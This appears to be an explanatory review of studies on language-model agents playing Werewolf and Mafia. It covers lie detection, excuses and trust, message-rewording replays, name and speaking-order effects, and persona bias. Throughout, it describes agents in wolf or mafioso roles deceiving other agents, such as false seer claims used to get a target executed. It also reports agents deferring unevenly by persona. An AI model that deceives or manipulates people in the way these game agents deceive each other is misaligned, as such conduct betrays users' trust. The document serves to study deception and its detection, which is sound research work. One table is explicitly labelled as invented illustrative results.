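Agarwal and colleagues report that when listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time. They caught 48–61% of the deceptive statements, and their overall accuracy was 52%. Speakers had labelled 69.4% of statements deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would have been right 69.4% of the time. The listeners' suspicion scores were only slightly better than chance at ranking deceptive statements above honest ones.

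Several of the numbers conflict. Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements over 100 games, but their breakdown by role contains 324. They report that wolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, but in the breakdown wolves labelled 56 of 74 statements deceptive, or 76%. The published counts of right and wrong guesses imply an accuracy of 57%, not 52%. They also don't name the model that played. The study is weak evidence about how well current models detect lies, though every version of its figures suggests that these agents were poor at it.

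Ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly the same share as the wolves did, partly because the instructions counted omissions as deception. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore have revealed little about who the wolves were. The belief-shift question is more useful to Petra because it is directly about which side a player is on.

A model that can spot a lie may still be misled by it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models outside games and found that they reliably recognized fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. An agent might similarly recognize that Mara's meeting is implausible if asked, yet ignore this when weighing everything said that day.

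*WOLF* has only indirect evidence on invented excuses. Listeners flagged 40% of statements that speakers had labelled as outright fabrications, compared with 51% of honest ones. The paper's discussion describes fabrications as easier to catch, but its table contradicts this. There were only 28 fabrications, and the paper does not report how many, if any, were excuses.

The program's method of updating suspicion would also favour excuses. After each statement, it calculates a player's new suspicion score as 70% of the latest rating plus 30% of the old score. Suppose Mara's score is 0.75 after her odd vote, and a listener rates her apology 0.2. Her score falls to 0.365, even if the listener never thought the apology explained the vote. An experiment on excuses would need to avoid this formula, because researchers would otherwise mistake the low weight on old scores for the model's forgiveness.

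### How an excuse could help a later accusation

The belief-shift results suggest that an excuse could matter most after everyone has stopped talking about it. Suppose Mara is a wolf, and Petra is about to stop trusting her because of an odd vote. Mara says she was in a meeting, and Petra goes on trusting her. The next day Mara accuses Ines. Among the largest open models, a trusted wolf's accusation raised suspicion of the target by 1.00 on average, while a distrusted wolf's lowered it by 0.12. If the excuse preserved Petra's trust in Mara, it would also make Petra more suspicious of Ines.

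This inference applies a finding about accusations to excuses. Yang and colleagues also did not assign trust at random, so the accusations that observers heard from trusted players may have differed in other ways from those they heard from distrusted ones. An excuse might also fail to preserve trust, or remind Petra of a vote she had forgotten. Researchers could test the inference by running otherwise identical games, giving Mara an excuse in half of them, having her make the same accusation a day later in all of them, and comparing how much Petra suspects Ines. If they measured only Petra's suspicion of Mara straight after the excuse, they could miss the later harm to Ines.

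The effect could reverse if players remember earlier games. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) gives agents memories of earlier rounds of Avalon, another game with hidden roles, so they can build reputations. With such memories, an observer like Petra could compare Mara's past excuses with the roles she turned out to have. If Mara had mentioned meetings mainly when she was a wolf, hearing that excuse again should make Petra less willing to believe her accusations.

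## Changing how a player speaks without changing what is said

Yang and colleagues compared direct accusations with softer ones, but these may have differed in evidence as well as wording, which are hard to separate in any recorded game. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) compares how wolves talk with how their games turn out, in Werewolf played in Chinese. It warns against treating links between the two as causal, since surviving longer can change what a wolf says. Isolating the effect of wording requires an experiment that changes the wording and keeps everything else the same.

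In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues took 30 games of Werewolf between language-model agents and reworded one player's messages without changing their meaning. They then replayed the day and looked for changes in the other players' votes and trust. They found no reliable effect in 4,335 replays. If that holds generally, the phrasing of Mara's excuse should matter little, and any response would come from what she claims. A modified version of the method could measure that response.

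### How the program separates content from wording

*LURK Werewolf* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the framework that runs these games. An agent's turn has up to three steps. First, the agent chooses one of 14 speech acts, such as claiming a role, questioning a statement or recommending an action, and fills in the details. For example, Player 7 might recommend that Player 2 vote to execute Player 1. The same model then turns this into an English sentence, usually with a reason. In the optional third step, a rewriter replaces the sentence with another version. The other players see only the final sentence. Players know one another by number, so names can't affect the results.

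The first experiment changed linguistic range, the variety of words and sentence structures a speaker uses. A "low" version of a message uses common words and simple sentences, a "high" version uses rarer words and more varied sentences, and a "neutral" version paraphrases the original at about the same level. In the low version of one message, Player 1's "only real move was to shut down the Seer's info", while in the high version "his sole substantive contribution was to stifle the Seer's information".

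Every rewrite has to pass a check before it enters the game. Simple rules reject a rewrite that drops a player's number or a role, adds a hedge such as "maybe", or turns agreement into disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna then lists the reasons in the original and checks that the rewrite still gives each of them. If the rules detect a possible change in the recommended action, the model checks that too. If a rewrite fails, the rewriter tries once more. If the second attempt also fails, the program delivers the original sentence, which happened for about 1% of the 3,615 rewrites.

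In a pilot study, two of the researchers compared passages without knowing which version was which, and both judged the low version more limited than the high one in all 14 pairs. The low versions were still quite sophisticated, however. When another model graded 18 of them on the European scale of language proficiency, it put 11 in the top band, along with every neutral, high and original passage. The pilot used a different rewriting model from the replays, and nobody has rated the replay rewrites by hand.

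### Replaying a day of the game

The program saved each game at the start of every day. For each counterfactual replay, it loaded one of these saves, picked a living player as the speaker, and rewrote everything that player said for the rest of the day. The others discussed, voted and acted at night as usual, then rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10 the next morning. Each living player took a turn as the speaker, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

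To reduce noise, the program reuses all the model's responses from before the speaker's first rewritten message. After that message, every player, including the speaker, generates new responses.

Li and colleagues also ran each replay without any rewriting. In these controls, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the choices made at night differed from the original game. Any effect of wording has to be measured as change beyond this control drift.

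*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why a hosted model's output varies even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. When two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the other players then respond to a different sentence.

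Even so, many experiments lack such a control. According to *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), earlier studies that restarted a model partway through a text did not measure how much the restart itself changed. In the first LURK study, Zou and colleagues found that 52.6% of later decisions changed when agents read ordinary sentences instead of bare speech acts, but some of those decisions would probably have changed on an identical rerun. Subtracting Li and colleagues' 14.2% would not correct for this, because Zou and colleagues used a different model.

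### Simpler and richer language

The range experiment used 1,445 replays. The table gives the control drift, then the differences between versions in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Other players' votes changed | Night choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Control drift | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Low minus control | +2.1 (-0.7 to +4.8) | +1.7 (-1.0 to +4.4) |
| Neutral minus control | -2.1 (-4.5 to +0.2) | -1.0 (-3.6 to +1.7) |
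| High minus control | +1.8 (-0.8 to +4.6) | +2.5 (+0.2 to +5.2) |
| Low minus neutral | +4.2 (+1.3 to +7.3) | +2.7 (-0.4 to +6.0) |
| High minus neutral | +3.9 (+1.2 to +6.5) | +3.4 (+0.6 to +6.6) |

Simpler and richer language each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase did. With six other voters, that is about one extra changed vote every four days. About half of the difference arises because the neutral paraphrase changed fewer votes than the control, which left the message unchanged. This half is probably chance, since there is no clear reason why paraphrasing a message would make a replay more faithful to the original.

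The researchers tested 15 differences, including those in reliability scores. If no real effects existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised the smallest, for the effect of richer language on votes, from 0.009 to 0.13. The researchers had named low against neutral as the primary comparison, and even when the correction covers only its three measures, its p-value for votes is 0.06.

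The 4,335 replays across both experiments are not independent of one another. If a vote in one game was close to a tie, it could flip in many replays of the same day. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Li and colleagues avoided this by treating the 30 games as the independent units.

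Agents might react to any change of style, whichever direction it takes. The amount of rewording could also explain the results. In the pilot, the neutral version changed about 10% of the original's words and punctuation, compared with 25% for low and 46% for high. Replacing more words gives the model more chances to respond differently. But the high version changed nearly twice as much text as the low one without changing more votes. A second paraphrase at the original level, with heavier rewording, would help separate the two explanations.

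A changed vote can go for or against the speaker, so the table doesn't measure who benefits. In a separate exploratory analysis, a speaker using simple language received 0.09 more votes per day than one using the neutral paraphrase, against a baseline of one vote. This difference was also too uncertain to rely on, and the speaker was no more likely to leave the game.

### Blunt and friendly speech

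The second experiment drew on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, which starts from "face", a person's public self-image. Accusations and requests can threaten face. A speaker may make them bluntly ("bald on-record"), with friendliness or solidarity ("positive politeness"), with deference ("negative politeness"), or only by hinting ("off-record").

Rewriting messages as hints often changed their meaning. Two of the researchers checked 49 rewrites, and both thought the meaning had survived in 12 of 13 deferential rewrites, 11 of 13 friendly ones and 7 of 10 blunt ones, but only 1 of 13 hints (8%). One original message called a player a likely wolf who was protecting his partner, while the hint left the other players to decide what "that pattern" usually meant. The two researchers often disagreed about whether meaning had survived, so the exact percentages are unreliable,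 but most of the losses they reported were in hints.

Li and colleagues therefore left hints out of the replays. They also left out deferential rewrites, which rely on hedging, because hedging an accusation also makes it sound less certain. This made the comparison cleaner, but the replays tested only blunt and friendly speech, so they do not show how agents respond to evasive or deferential speakers.

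In four separate settings, one player was blunt to everyone, friendly to everyone, friendly only to the players it trusted, or friendly only to those it distrusted. The last two settings test whether agents treat friendliness as a sign of a relationship. A friendly version of "vote to execute P2 today" began with "let's stick together on this one".

Across 2,890 replays, the share of votes that changed under the four settings ranged from 1.4 percentage points below the control to 1.0 point above it, and every interval included zero. The share of night choices that changed was 1.4 to 2.3 points above the control. Only the blunt setting's interval for night choices excluded zero, and that difference was not significant after correction for 12 tests. Matching friendliness to trust also made no consistent difference.

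The blunt setting had the largest effect on night choices, even though it should have changed the style least. In 30 separate games with no rewriting, the judging model classed 88% of the utterances it examined as already blunt. The program also delivered the original sentence for 11% of the blunt rewrites because both attempts had failed the check. The effect is therefore more likely to come from chance, or from rewording in general, than from bluntness.

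Control drift for votes was 16.0% in this experiment and 14.2% in the first, although the underlying games were the same. This 1.8-point gap is about as large as several of the differences the experiments were meant to measure.

Bluntness would hardly help Petra identify a wolf, because in the separate games wolves were blunt in 87% of their utterances and every other role in 86–89%. A test of all the non-blunt styles together found no difference between roles (p = 0.73), but combining them could hide differences in how often roles used each style. Positive politeness made up 10% of wolves' utterances and about 6% of the village side's, while hints made up 1% of wolves' utterances and about 4% of the village side's.

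Petra should not rely on the figures for positive politeness, because the researchers did not check these labels by hand and the judging model disagreed with itself on 81 of the 178 non-blunt utterances. If the figures were exactly right, one friendly remark should raise her suspicion of the speaker from 0.33 to about 0.44. The replays offer one other hint in the same direction, since village-side agents rated a player who was friendly to everyone 0.08 points lower on the ten-point scale (uncorrected p = 0.012, exploratory analysis). Both results might easily be chance, so a larger study could look at friendliness separately.

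### How much the null result rules out

The experiments are much more informative about trust than about votes. The main trust measure is the average size of the change in reliability scores, in either direction. Scores moved by an average of 0.62 points in the controls, and no rewrite added more than about 0.03 points to that, even at the upper end of its interval.

This measure can miss a rewrite's effect on scores because it ignores the direction of each change. Suppose that in a control replay one player's score rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, so the average size of the change is 1. If a rewrite lowered both scores by half a point, the changes would be +0.5 and -1.5, and the average size would still be 1. Friendly speech, for example, had no effect on the main measure even though village-side agents rated the speaker slightly lower.

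Li and colleagues also published the average score that village-side agents gave the speaker, which doesn't have this problem. In the range experiment, none of the intervals for that score extended more than 0.09 points from zero, and the interval for friendly speech ran from -0.14 to -0.02, so a large loss of trust by the following morning is very unlikely. A brief loss during the discussion is still possible, because the agents gave their ratings after the vote and the night, when they had often learned a dead player's role.

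The effect on votes is less certain. For simple language compared with the control, the interval is about ±2.75 points, which implies a standard error of 1.4. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) uses the rule that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 4 points here. If simple language changed votes by 2 points more than the control did, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time, and correcting for multiple tests would lower that chance further.

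Small effects from changing how a player speaks would not be surprising. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested older models on questions phrased in different tones. Most differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but in 27 of 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, the models were more accurate with the more courteous wording.

All the players in the replays also ran on the same model, DeepSeek Flash, and other models may be more sensitive to how a player speaks. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues had agents make a final decision for a group after hearing from the others. They report that the length and style of an opponent's arguments strongly influenced these decisions. But changing an argument's length or style may also change the points it makes.

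*Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (Watanabe and Kano, 2025) found even larger effects with the older GPT-4o. Five neutral agents listened to a debate about two training plans with meaningless names. Four agents promoted one plan with warm appeals to trust, and four promoted the other by arousing worry. The warm side won 84% of the votes when the question was which plan to choose, and the side that aroused worry won 88.5% when the question was which plan to reject.

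The debaters also invented facts, so this was not a clean test of wording. In the printed discussion, one says her preferred plan has a proven record, and another claims to have researched his in detail. The same two researchers later ran another version, described in Japanese in *大規模言語モデルとの対話では否定表現で否定的な意思決定を誘導できる*. They found no steering effect when the question was which plan to choose, though negative messages might still influence which plan the agents rejected.

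Results from their Werewolf agents also suggest that what a player says matters more than how they say it. In five-player games, an agent on the wolves' side tried to turn the vote against a chosen player 15 times, and that player left the game 11 times. In the successful games, the agent had usually started the day by claiming to be the seer and announcing that the target was a wolf. In thirteen-player games, the wolves mostly hinted that something was suspicious, and the target left in only 2 of 27 attempts. The comparison is rough because larger games differ in other ways. Still, a false seer result gives the other players much more to act on than a remark about suspicious timing.

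### A proposed test of excuses

An excuse also adds content. The rewriter in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* has instructions not to add claims, so it could not produce Mara's excuse. The following new proposal adapts the paper's method to excuses.

The experimenter would load a saved game on the morning after Mara's vote for Ines and insert one sentence from her before anyone questions her. In half the replays she would say, "Sorry, I was in a meeting and only caught half of this." In the others she would say, "It is a new day and we have another vote to make." The second sentence is needed because agents might respond to the presence of an extra message rather than to the excuse. Both sentences have twelve words because Ko and colleagues found that longer arguments had more influence.

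The experimenter would also vary whether Mara has anything to explain. She votes for Ines in both versions of the history, and only the name in her earlier promise changes. In one version she promises to vote for Tomas, and in the other she promises to vote for Ines. To keep the rest of the history believable, the experimenter would need saved games in which nobody replied to the promise.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to study apologies. Its agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The researchers told the agents how the previous round had gone instead of letting them play it, so they controlled whether either agent had anything to apologize for. They also limited messages to 30 words because length can affect how people read them. Claude Opus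 4.8 apologized even when both sides had cooperated. But the agents chose for themselves whether to apologize, so an apology and whatever followed it could have had a common cause. Inserting Mara's excuse at random avoids this problem.

The next table shows invented results, where each figure is the average probability that village-side agents give to Mara being a wolf.

| Mara's message | She broke her promise | She kept her promise |
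|---|---|---|
| Excuse | 42% | 36% |
| Neutral sentence | 50% | 33% |

Breaking the promise raises suspicion by 17 points when Mara doesn't explain it. The excuse takes back 8 of those points, but adds 3 when there is nothing to excuse. The effect that depends on the broken promise is

$$(42-50)-(36-33)=-11\text{ points}$$

The second column is useful because agents might be less suspicious of any speaker who apologizes. If the excuse lowered suspicion by 8 points in both columns, the effect would come from the apology or the mention of a meeting, and would have little to do with explaining the vote.

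A third message could separate the effect of the excuse from that of the admission it contains. Mara could say, "I said Tomas and then voted Ines, and that was my mistake." This also has twelve words, but it makes sense only when she has broken her promise. If it lowered suspicion as much as the meeting excuse did, agents would be rewarding her for acknowledging the contradiction. The experimenter would also need many versions of each message, since the particular wording of a single sentence might affect the result.

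The experimenter should ask each agent about its suspicions immediately after the message, as in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, rather than the next morning. The question should be private, and the answer should be left out of the agent's later prompts so that asking cannot influence the vote. The experimenter should also count votes against Mara separately from changed votes, because an excuse that added one vote against her and removed another would otherwise look like two changes.

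Running 120 games instead of 30 would halve the intervals, because their width shrinks with the square root of the number of games. For a simple comparison between the excuse and the neutral sentence, the interval for votes would fall from ±2.75 points to about ±1.4. The calculation that produced -11 combines four averages, so its interval would be about 1.4 times as wide if their errors are similar and independent. That is about ±1.9 points with 120 games, and narrowing it to ±1.4 would take about 240. These estimates assume that each game has as many usable days and speakers as before, which may be optimistic because not every game contains a suitable promise.

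Replaying the same games more often only partly substitutes for adding different games. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Extra answers average out a model's randomness but cannot remove the differences between questions. Replays likewise cannot remove the differences between games.

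Cost would not be much of an obstacle. Li and colleagues spent about $195 on both replay experiments, or between 2 and 6 cents per replay. With 120 games, running the four combinations in the table twice for each player and day would take about 9,200 replays. At those prices, the replays would cost roughly $220 to $510, not including the original games. Using several models would cost more but would show whether the result was specific to DeepSeek.

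A sensible response to an excuse depends on how often wolves and villagers make it in ordinary play, which this test would not show because the experimenter assigns the excuse. LURK's list of speech acts doesn't include excuses, so an agent can make one only as part of another act, such as answering a question. Adding "excuse" to the list would let researchers count how often each side chooses it without intervention. Agents would probably make more excuses than usual if they saw it listed, so the difference between wolves and villagers would be more informative than the total.

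## Effects of players' names and speaking order in a four-player Mafia game

Players in Li and colleagues' replays knew one another only by number, so names could not affect the votes. Mini-Mafia, the game in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, randomly assigns the names Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana and shuffles the speaking order, so neither carries information about a player's role. With 14,000 games, the researchers could measure fairly small effects of name and speaking order.

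### One vote decides the game

Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the program always has the mafioso kill a villager and the detective investigate the mafioso. By day, the detective knows who the mafioso is, while the surviving villager knows only their own role. The three survivors each send two messages of at most 200 characters, then vote once. If the detective and the mafioso vote against each other, the villager decides the game by choosing which of them to believe.

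The agents don't know that the night is fixed. As far as the villager can tell, the real detective may be dead and the player claiming the role may be lying. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable, but villagers in the printed games object both to detectives who speak early and to those who wait. Alice questioned the detective, Diana, for speaking up so early, then voted against her. In a longer version of the game, a detective held back his finding. Another villager told him that a real detective would have revealed it decisively, and he lost the vote too.

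### A formula for the villager's choice

The revised version of the paper describes each model with three numbers. The number *m* is its skill at deceiving as the mafioso, *d* is its skill at getting the truth across as the detective, and *v* is its skill at detection as the villager. If *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, the formula is

$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\times(m-d)$$

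The logit, or log-odds, is zero when both sides are equally likely to win and positive when the mafioso is the favourite.

Three assumptions are enough to derive the formula. One is that the log-odds depend only on *v* and on the gap between the two speakers, *x* = *m* − *d*, so they can be written as a function *f*(*x*, *v*). Another is that equally skilled speakers each win half the time, whoever the villager is, so *f*(0, *v*) = 0. The last is that a villager with no skill at detection votes at random, so *f*(*x*, 0) = 0 however large the gap. Near zero, a second-order expansion approximates any smooth function of *x* and *v* as

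$$f(x,v)\approx a+bx+cv+ex^2+gxv+hv^2$$

Setting *x* to zero must give zero for every *v*, which eliminates *a*, *cv* and *hv*². Setting *v* to zero eliminates *bx* and *ex*² in the same way. Only *gxv* is left, and choosing the units so that *g* = 1 gives the formula.

If *v* = 1 and *m* − *d* = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and the mafioso wins 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of games. Doubling *v* raises that to 73%, so a villager who is supposedly better at detection loses more often. This happens because *v* measures how strongly the villager responds to the gap between the speakers, which helps the town only when the detective is ahead. If the gap is −0.5, doubling *v* cuts the mafioso's win rate from 38% to 27%.

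### How well the formula predicts results

The researchers ran 100 games with each of 140 combinations of ten models. To test the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the mafioso's win rate in the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for a baseline, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 9 and 18 percentage points. Predicting the overall average every time would give an error close to the baseline's.

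With only 100 games per combination, chance alone would add about 0.002 to the squared error, so the formula captures most of the real differences. It uses three numbers per model, thirty in all. However, at least two of the three players in every combination ran on the same model, so the test doesn't measure how well the formula predicts games between three different models.

The formula is also less accurate when one speaker is much more skilled than the other, as expected, because it is an approximation around a skill gap of zero. The largest errors are in combinations where it predicts a high win rate for the mafioso.

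The published win counts also differ from the formula in another way. When Mistral 7B played both the detective and the mafioso, the town won 70 of 100 games with Grok 3 Mini as the villager but only 43 with Claude Opus 4.1. The gap between the speakers was the same for both villagers, and based on how the two villagers compared in other pairings, the formula would predict about 60 wins with Opus. This result was picked out afterwards because it was surprising, so it overstates the formula's usual error, but it suggests that a villager's skill may depend on who is talking.

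### Scores from an older generation of models

As villagers, the models voted for the mafioso between 50.6% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 85.7% (Grok 3 Mini) of the time. Random voting would give 50%, because a villager chooses between two other players. Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested.

The scores may also reflect more than detection. In her last message, Alice, played by Sonnet 4, said she was leaning towards believing Diana, but her recorded vote just afterwards was to arrest Diana. The program replaces any vote in the wrong format with a random one, which could explain the contradiction. Alice may also have changed her mind. Counting the replaced votes would show whether formatting explains part of Sonnet's score.

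The prompt also affected the models' deception scores. When the researchers cut it from about 800 words to 12, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2. A ranking from one prompt is therefore a rough guide to how the same models would rank with another.

### Bob and Diana

Players called Bob won 55.96% of their games, compared with 55.55% for Alice, 54.16% for Charlie and 53.76% for Diana. The gap between Bob and Diana is 2.20 points (standard error 0.68). All four win rates are above 50% because the town usually won and two of the three survivors were on its side.

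This makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Bob and Diana have the best and worst results of the four names, so the difference between them is the largest of six possible pairwise differences. The names' results are also linked, because players in the same game either win together or win at each other's expense. Allowing for this link raises the standard error to about 0.76, and correcting for six comparisons then gives a p-value of about 0.02. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

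The win rates pool all the roles a surviving player can have, which makes the effect harder to interpret. A trusted name should help a mafioso to deceive and a detective to be believed, but a villager has little use for one. If the villager's name made no difference, the gap between Bob and Diana would have to average 3.3 points in the other two roles to produce 2.2 overall. The researchers extend their formula for names by adding a term, β, to the log-odds:

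$$\text{logit}(p)=v\times(m-d)+\beta$$

Here β depends only on the mafioso's name. The pooled 2.20 points also include games in which Bob or Diana was the detective or the villager, so they cannot be converted directly into β. Separate win rates for each role would solve this.

The paper also reports a mild gender bias, with players with male names winning 55.06% of the time and those with female names 54.66%. The difference of 0.40 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.48, so it is not evidence of a bias. The win rates for the two male names differ by 1.8 points, as do those for the two female names, and Alice won more often than Charlie. With only two names for each gender, even a larger difference might have come from the particular names rather than from gender.

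Explanations unrelated to gender are also possible. Alice and Bob are standard names in computer science textbook examples, so models may have seen them in many passages where the speakers are reliable. The voting prompt also lists the candidates. If the list is always alphabetical, Diana is always last, and the models could be responding to her position. Shuffling the list and using many more names would help separate these explanations.

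Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, tested gender more directly in seven-player Werewolf, using an older model, GLM-3. They changed the gender information in an agent's prompt at a fixed point in the game, then checked whether the agent chose a different target at night, voted differently or changed its view of who was reliable. In some comparisons they changed the other players' genders, which tests a persona cue, and in others the agent's own gender, which is a very simple assigned persona.

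They found that guards and werewolves were especially sensitive to gender, and that some bias remained when only first names indicated a player's gender. Some agents mentioned gender in their reasoning. One guard decided to protect the only other male player, and a wolf argued that killing a particular woman was strategic because she might be a villager. Such reasoning is stronger evidence of a gender effect than a difference in results between Bob and Diana. However, some of the changed choices may be due to control drift, as in Li and colleagues' replays.

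### The last word

Speaking order had a larger effect than names. Detectives won 71.69% of games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.59% of all games, a gain of 7.10 points. Mafiosi won 41.45% when they spoke last and 35.41% overall, a gain of 6.04 points, while villagers gained nothing from speaking last.

These figures understate the advantage of speaking last, because "all games" includes the third of games in which the player did speak last. Detectives who didn't speak last must have won about 61% of the time, so the advantage over them is closer to 11 points. The town won 71.7% of games in which the detective spoke last and 58.6% of those in which the mafioso did, an even larger gap of 13.1 points.

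The next table converts the effects to log-odds, the scale the formula uses. Each value is the change in log-odds needed to raise a 50% win rate by as many percentage points as the effect.

| Comparison | Difference in win rate | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and Diana, all roles | 2.2 points | 0.09 |
| Mafioso speaks last, compared with all games | 6.0 points | 0.24 |
| Detective speaks last, compared with all games | 7.1 points | 0.29 |
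| Detective speaks last, compared with mafioso speaking last | 13.1 points | 0.54 |

In the worked example, a gap of 0.5 between the speakers' skills moved the log-odds by 0.5. Letting the detective rather than the mafioso speak last has about the same effect. Names have a much smaller effect, even if excluding the villager raises it to 3.3 points.

Villagers who respond to a player's name are making a mistake in this game, but it is harder to judge whether they are wrong to favor the last speaker. The last speaker can answer everyone else without being answered. If villagers believe the detective more often when the detective speaks last, they may be responding to a better argument, or they may be giving too much weight to the most recent message. Researchers could test this by showing a villager the same messages in different orders and checking whether the vote changes. This would work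 best with messages that don't refer to one another.

Outside games, the advantage can go to the first speaker instead. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), one strong model and two copies of a weaker one discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority decided the final answer. On questions where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group ended up with one side's answer, the group adopted the strong model's answer 79.84% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last.

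All three agents in that study were trying to find the right answer and could change their minds, so the others could adopt an early answer and repeat it as their own. In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso and the detective will not persuade each other, and only the villager can be persuaded. The debate also compared speaking first with speaking after two copies of the same model. Those copies may already have agreed on an answer, so part of the strong model's disadvantage could come from facing a united majority.

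The debate paper also cites an experiment by Zhang et al. (2026), who reordered opinions that agents had written independently and found that later ones had more influence. Models may therefore give the same message more weight when it comes last, though an early speaker can gain more by shaping what the others say.

Both results depend on the program setting the speaking order. In an open chat, players decide when to speak, so speaking last could be a clue to a player's role.

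### What four players leave out

The lone mafioso has no partner to protect, and a villager has no allies whose votes might matter. The game lasts only one day, so nobody can build a reputation or break a promise from the day before. Mara would have no chance to use her excuse, because the game ends with the vote she would need to explain. Every agent receives every message and has a turn in both rounds, so none can miss part of the discussion.

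If an agent puts its message in the wrong format, the program tells the other players that the agent stayed silent. In the second round, that agent could truthfully blame a technical problem. Researchers could test the effect of such excuses by suppressing a random speaker's first message and adding an apology to half of the affected players' second messages. If the apology changed the win rate by 7 percentage points, about 800 games with it and 800 without would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a 2-point effect, close to the one for names, would take about 10,000 games of each kind.

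In one printed transcript, a mafioso answers an accusation by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The villager says the dream isn't evidence, but still votes against the detective, who hasn't explained his investigation in as much detail as she wanted. The mafioso then votes for the villager by mistake, which causes a three-way tie, and loses the random draw. The dream may not have helped the mafioso, since the villager's stated objection was to the detective's claim.

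The detective in the longer game, who revealed his finding late, comes closest to making an excuse. He says he waited to watch the others' reactions and avoid becoming a target. This presents his silence as strategy rather than inattention, and the strategy is sensible in ordinary Mafia. The villager still votes against him, but she had called his claim convenient before he explained the delay, so the explanation may have made no difference.

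## Personas assigned to agents: whom the group believes and who gives in

A name such as Diana gives very little information about a player. Designers often write a whole character into an agent's prompt, partly so that their agents don't all behave alike. If the other players know about the character, they may believe the agent more or less. The character may also change how the agent behaves, for example by making it quicker to drop an accusation.

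An ordinary game mixes a persona's effect on the agent that has it with its effect on the other agents. If Mara is told to play an anxious accountant and the group votes her out, the others may have distrusted accountants, or Mara may have defended herself badly. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) separated the two effects by giving a persona to only one agent in a pair and controlling which agent had to make the decision.

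### The same argument from different speakers

The pairs worked on two tasks. In one, they started with different answers to a graduate-level science question, read each other's reasoning and could then change their answers. In the other, one agent tried to change its partner's stance on a claim, such as that police officers should have to wear body cameras. The tasks used 455 questions and 854 claims, and the researchers had removed any claims about gender or race. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models.

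The researchers used the same models to write the opening statements in advance. To measure trustworthiness, they had an agent without a persona read a statement from a partner described as, for example, a woman or a Black person, and counted how often the agent adopted the partner's position. The statement stayed the same while the description changed, so the agent could only be reacting to the description. The table shows how often the agent adopted the partner's position, as a percentage of cases, for four of the nine personas.

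| Task and model | No persona | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Science, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 43.6 | 52.9 | 46.1 | 54.5 |
| Science, DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 67.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 77.5 |
| Persuasion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 47.5 |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 82.1 |

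White personas were less persuasive than Black, Asian and Hispanic ones in all six rows. Male personas ranked last of the five gender personas in four rows, but first for DeepSeek on science questions. Across all the tests, the gap between the most and least trusted persona averaged 6.7 percentage points. The gaps of one to three points on science questions for GPT-4o and DeepSeek could easily be due to chance, but the larger gaps in the persuasion task are statistically significant.

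Li, Liu and Feng compare this pattern with growing public distrust of elites. In the persuasion task, describing the speaker as White lowered agreement by 1.5 to 3.7 points compared with giving no persona, while describing the speaker as Black raised it by 6.7 to 9.6 points. Most of the gap therefore came from extra deference to Black speakers, which suggests a different explanation. Training may discourage models from contradicting people in groups that face discrimination, though the experiment doesn't test this.

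The rates in the persuasion task also depend on an unusual instruction to the deciding agent to state its stance without justifying it. The researchers added this instruction because Gemini and DeepSeek hardly ever changed their stance after one round, and it made the models much easier to persuade. An agent in Werewolf normally has to explain itself, so it may be harder to persuade.

These gaps are mistakes, whatever their cause, because the argument didn't change and the researchers chose the personas without regard to who was right. Likewise, if the program in Werewolf assigned characters and roles independently, Petra should judge Mara's excuse the same way whatever kind of person Mara appears to be.

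### Which agents hold their ground

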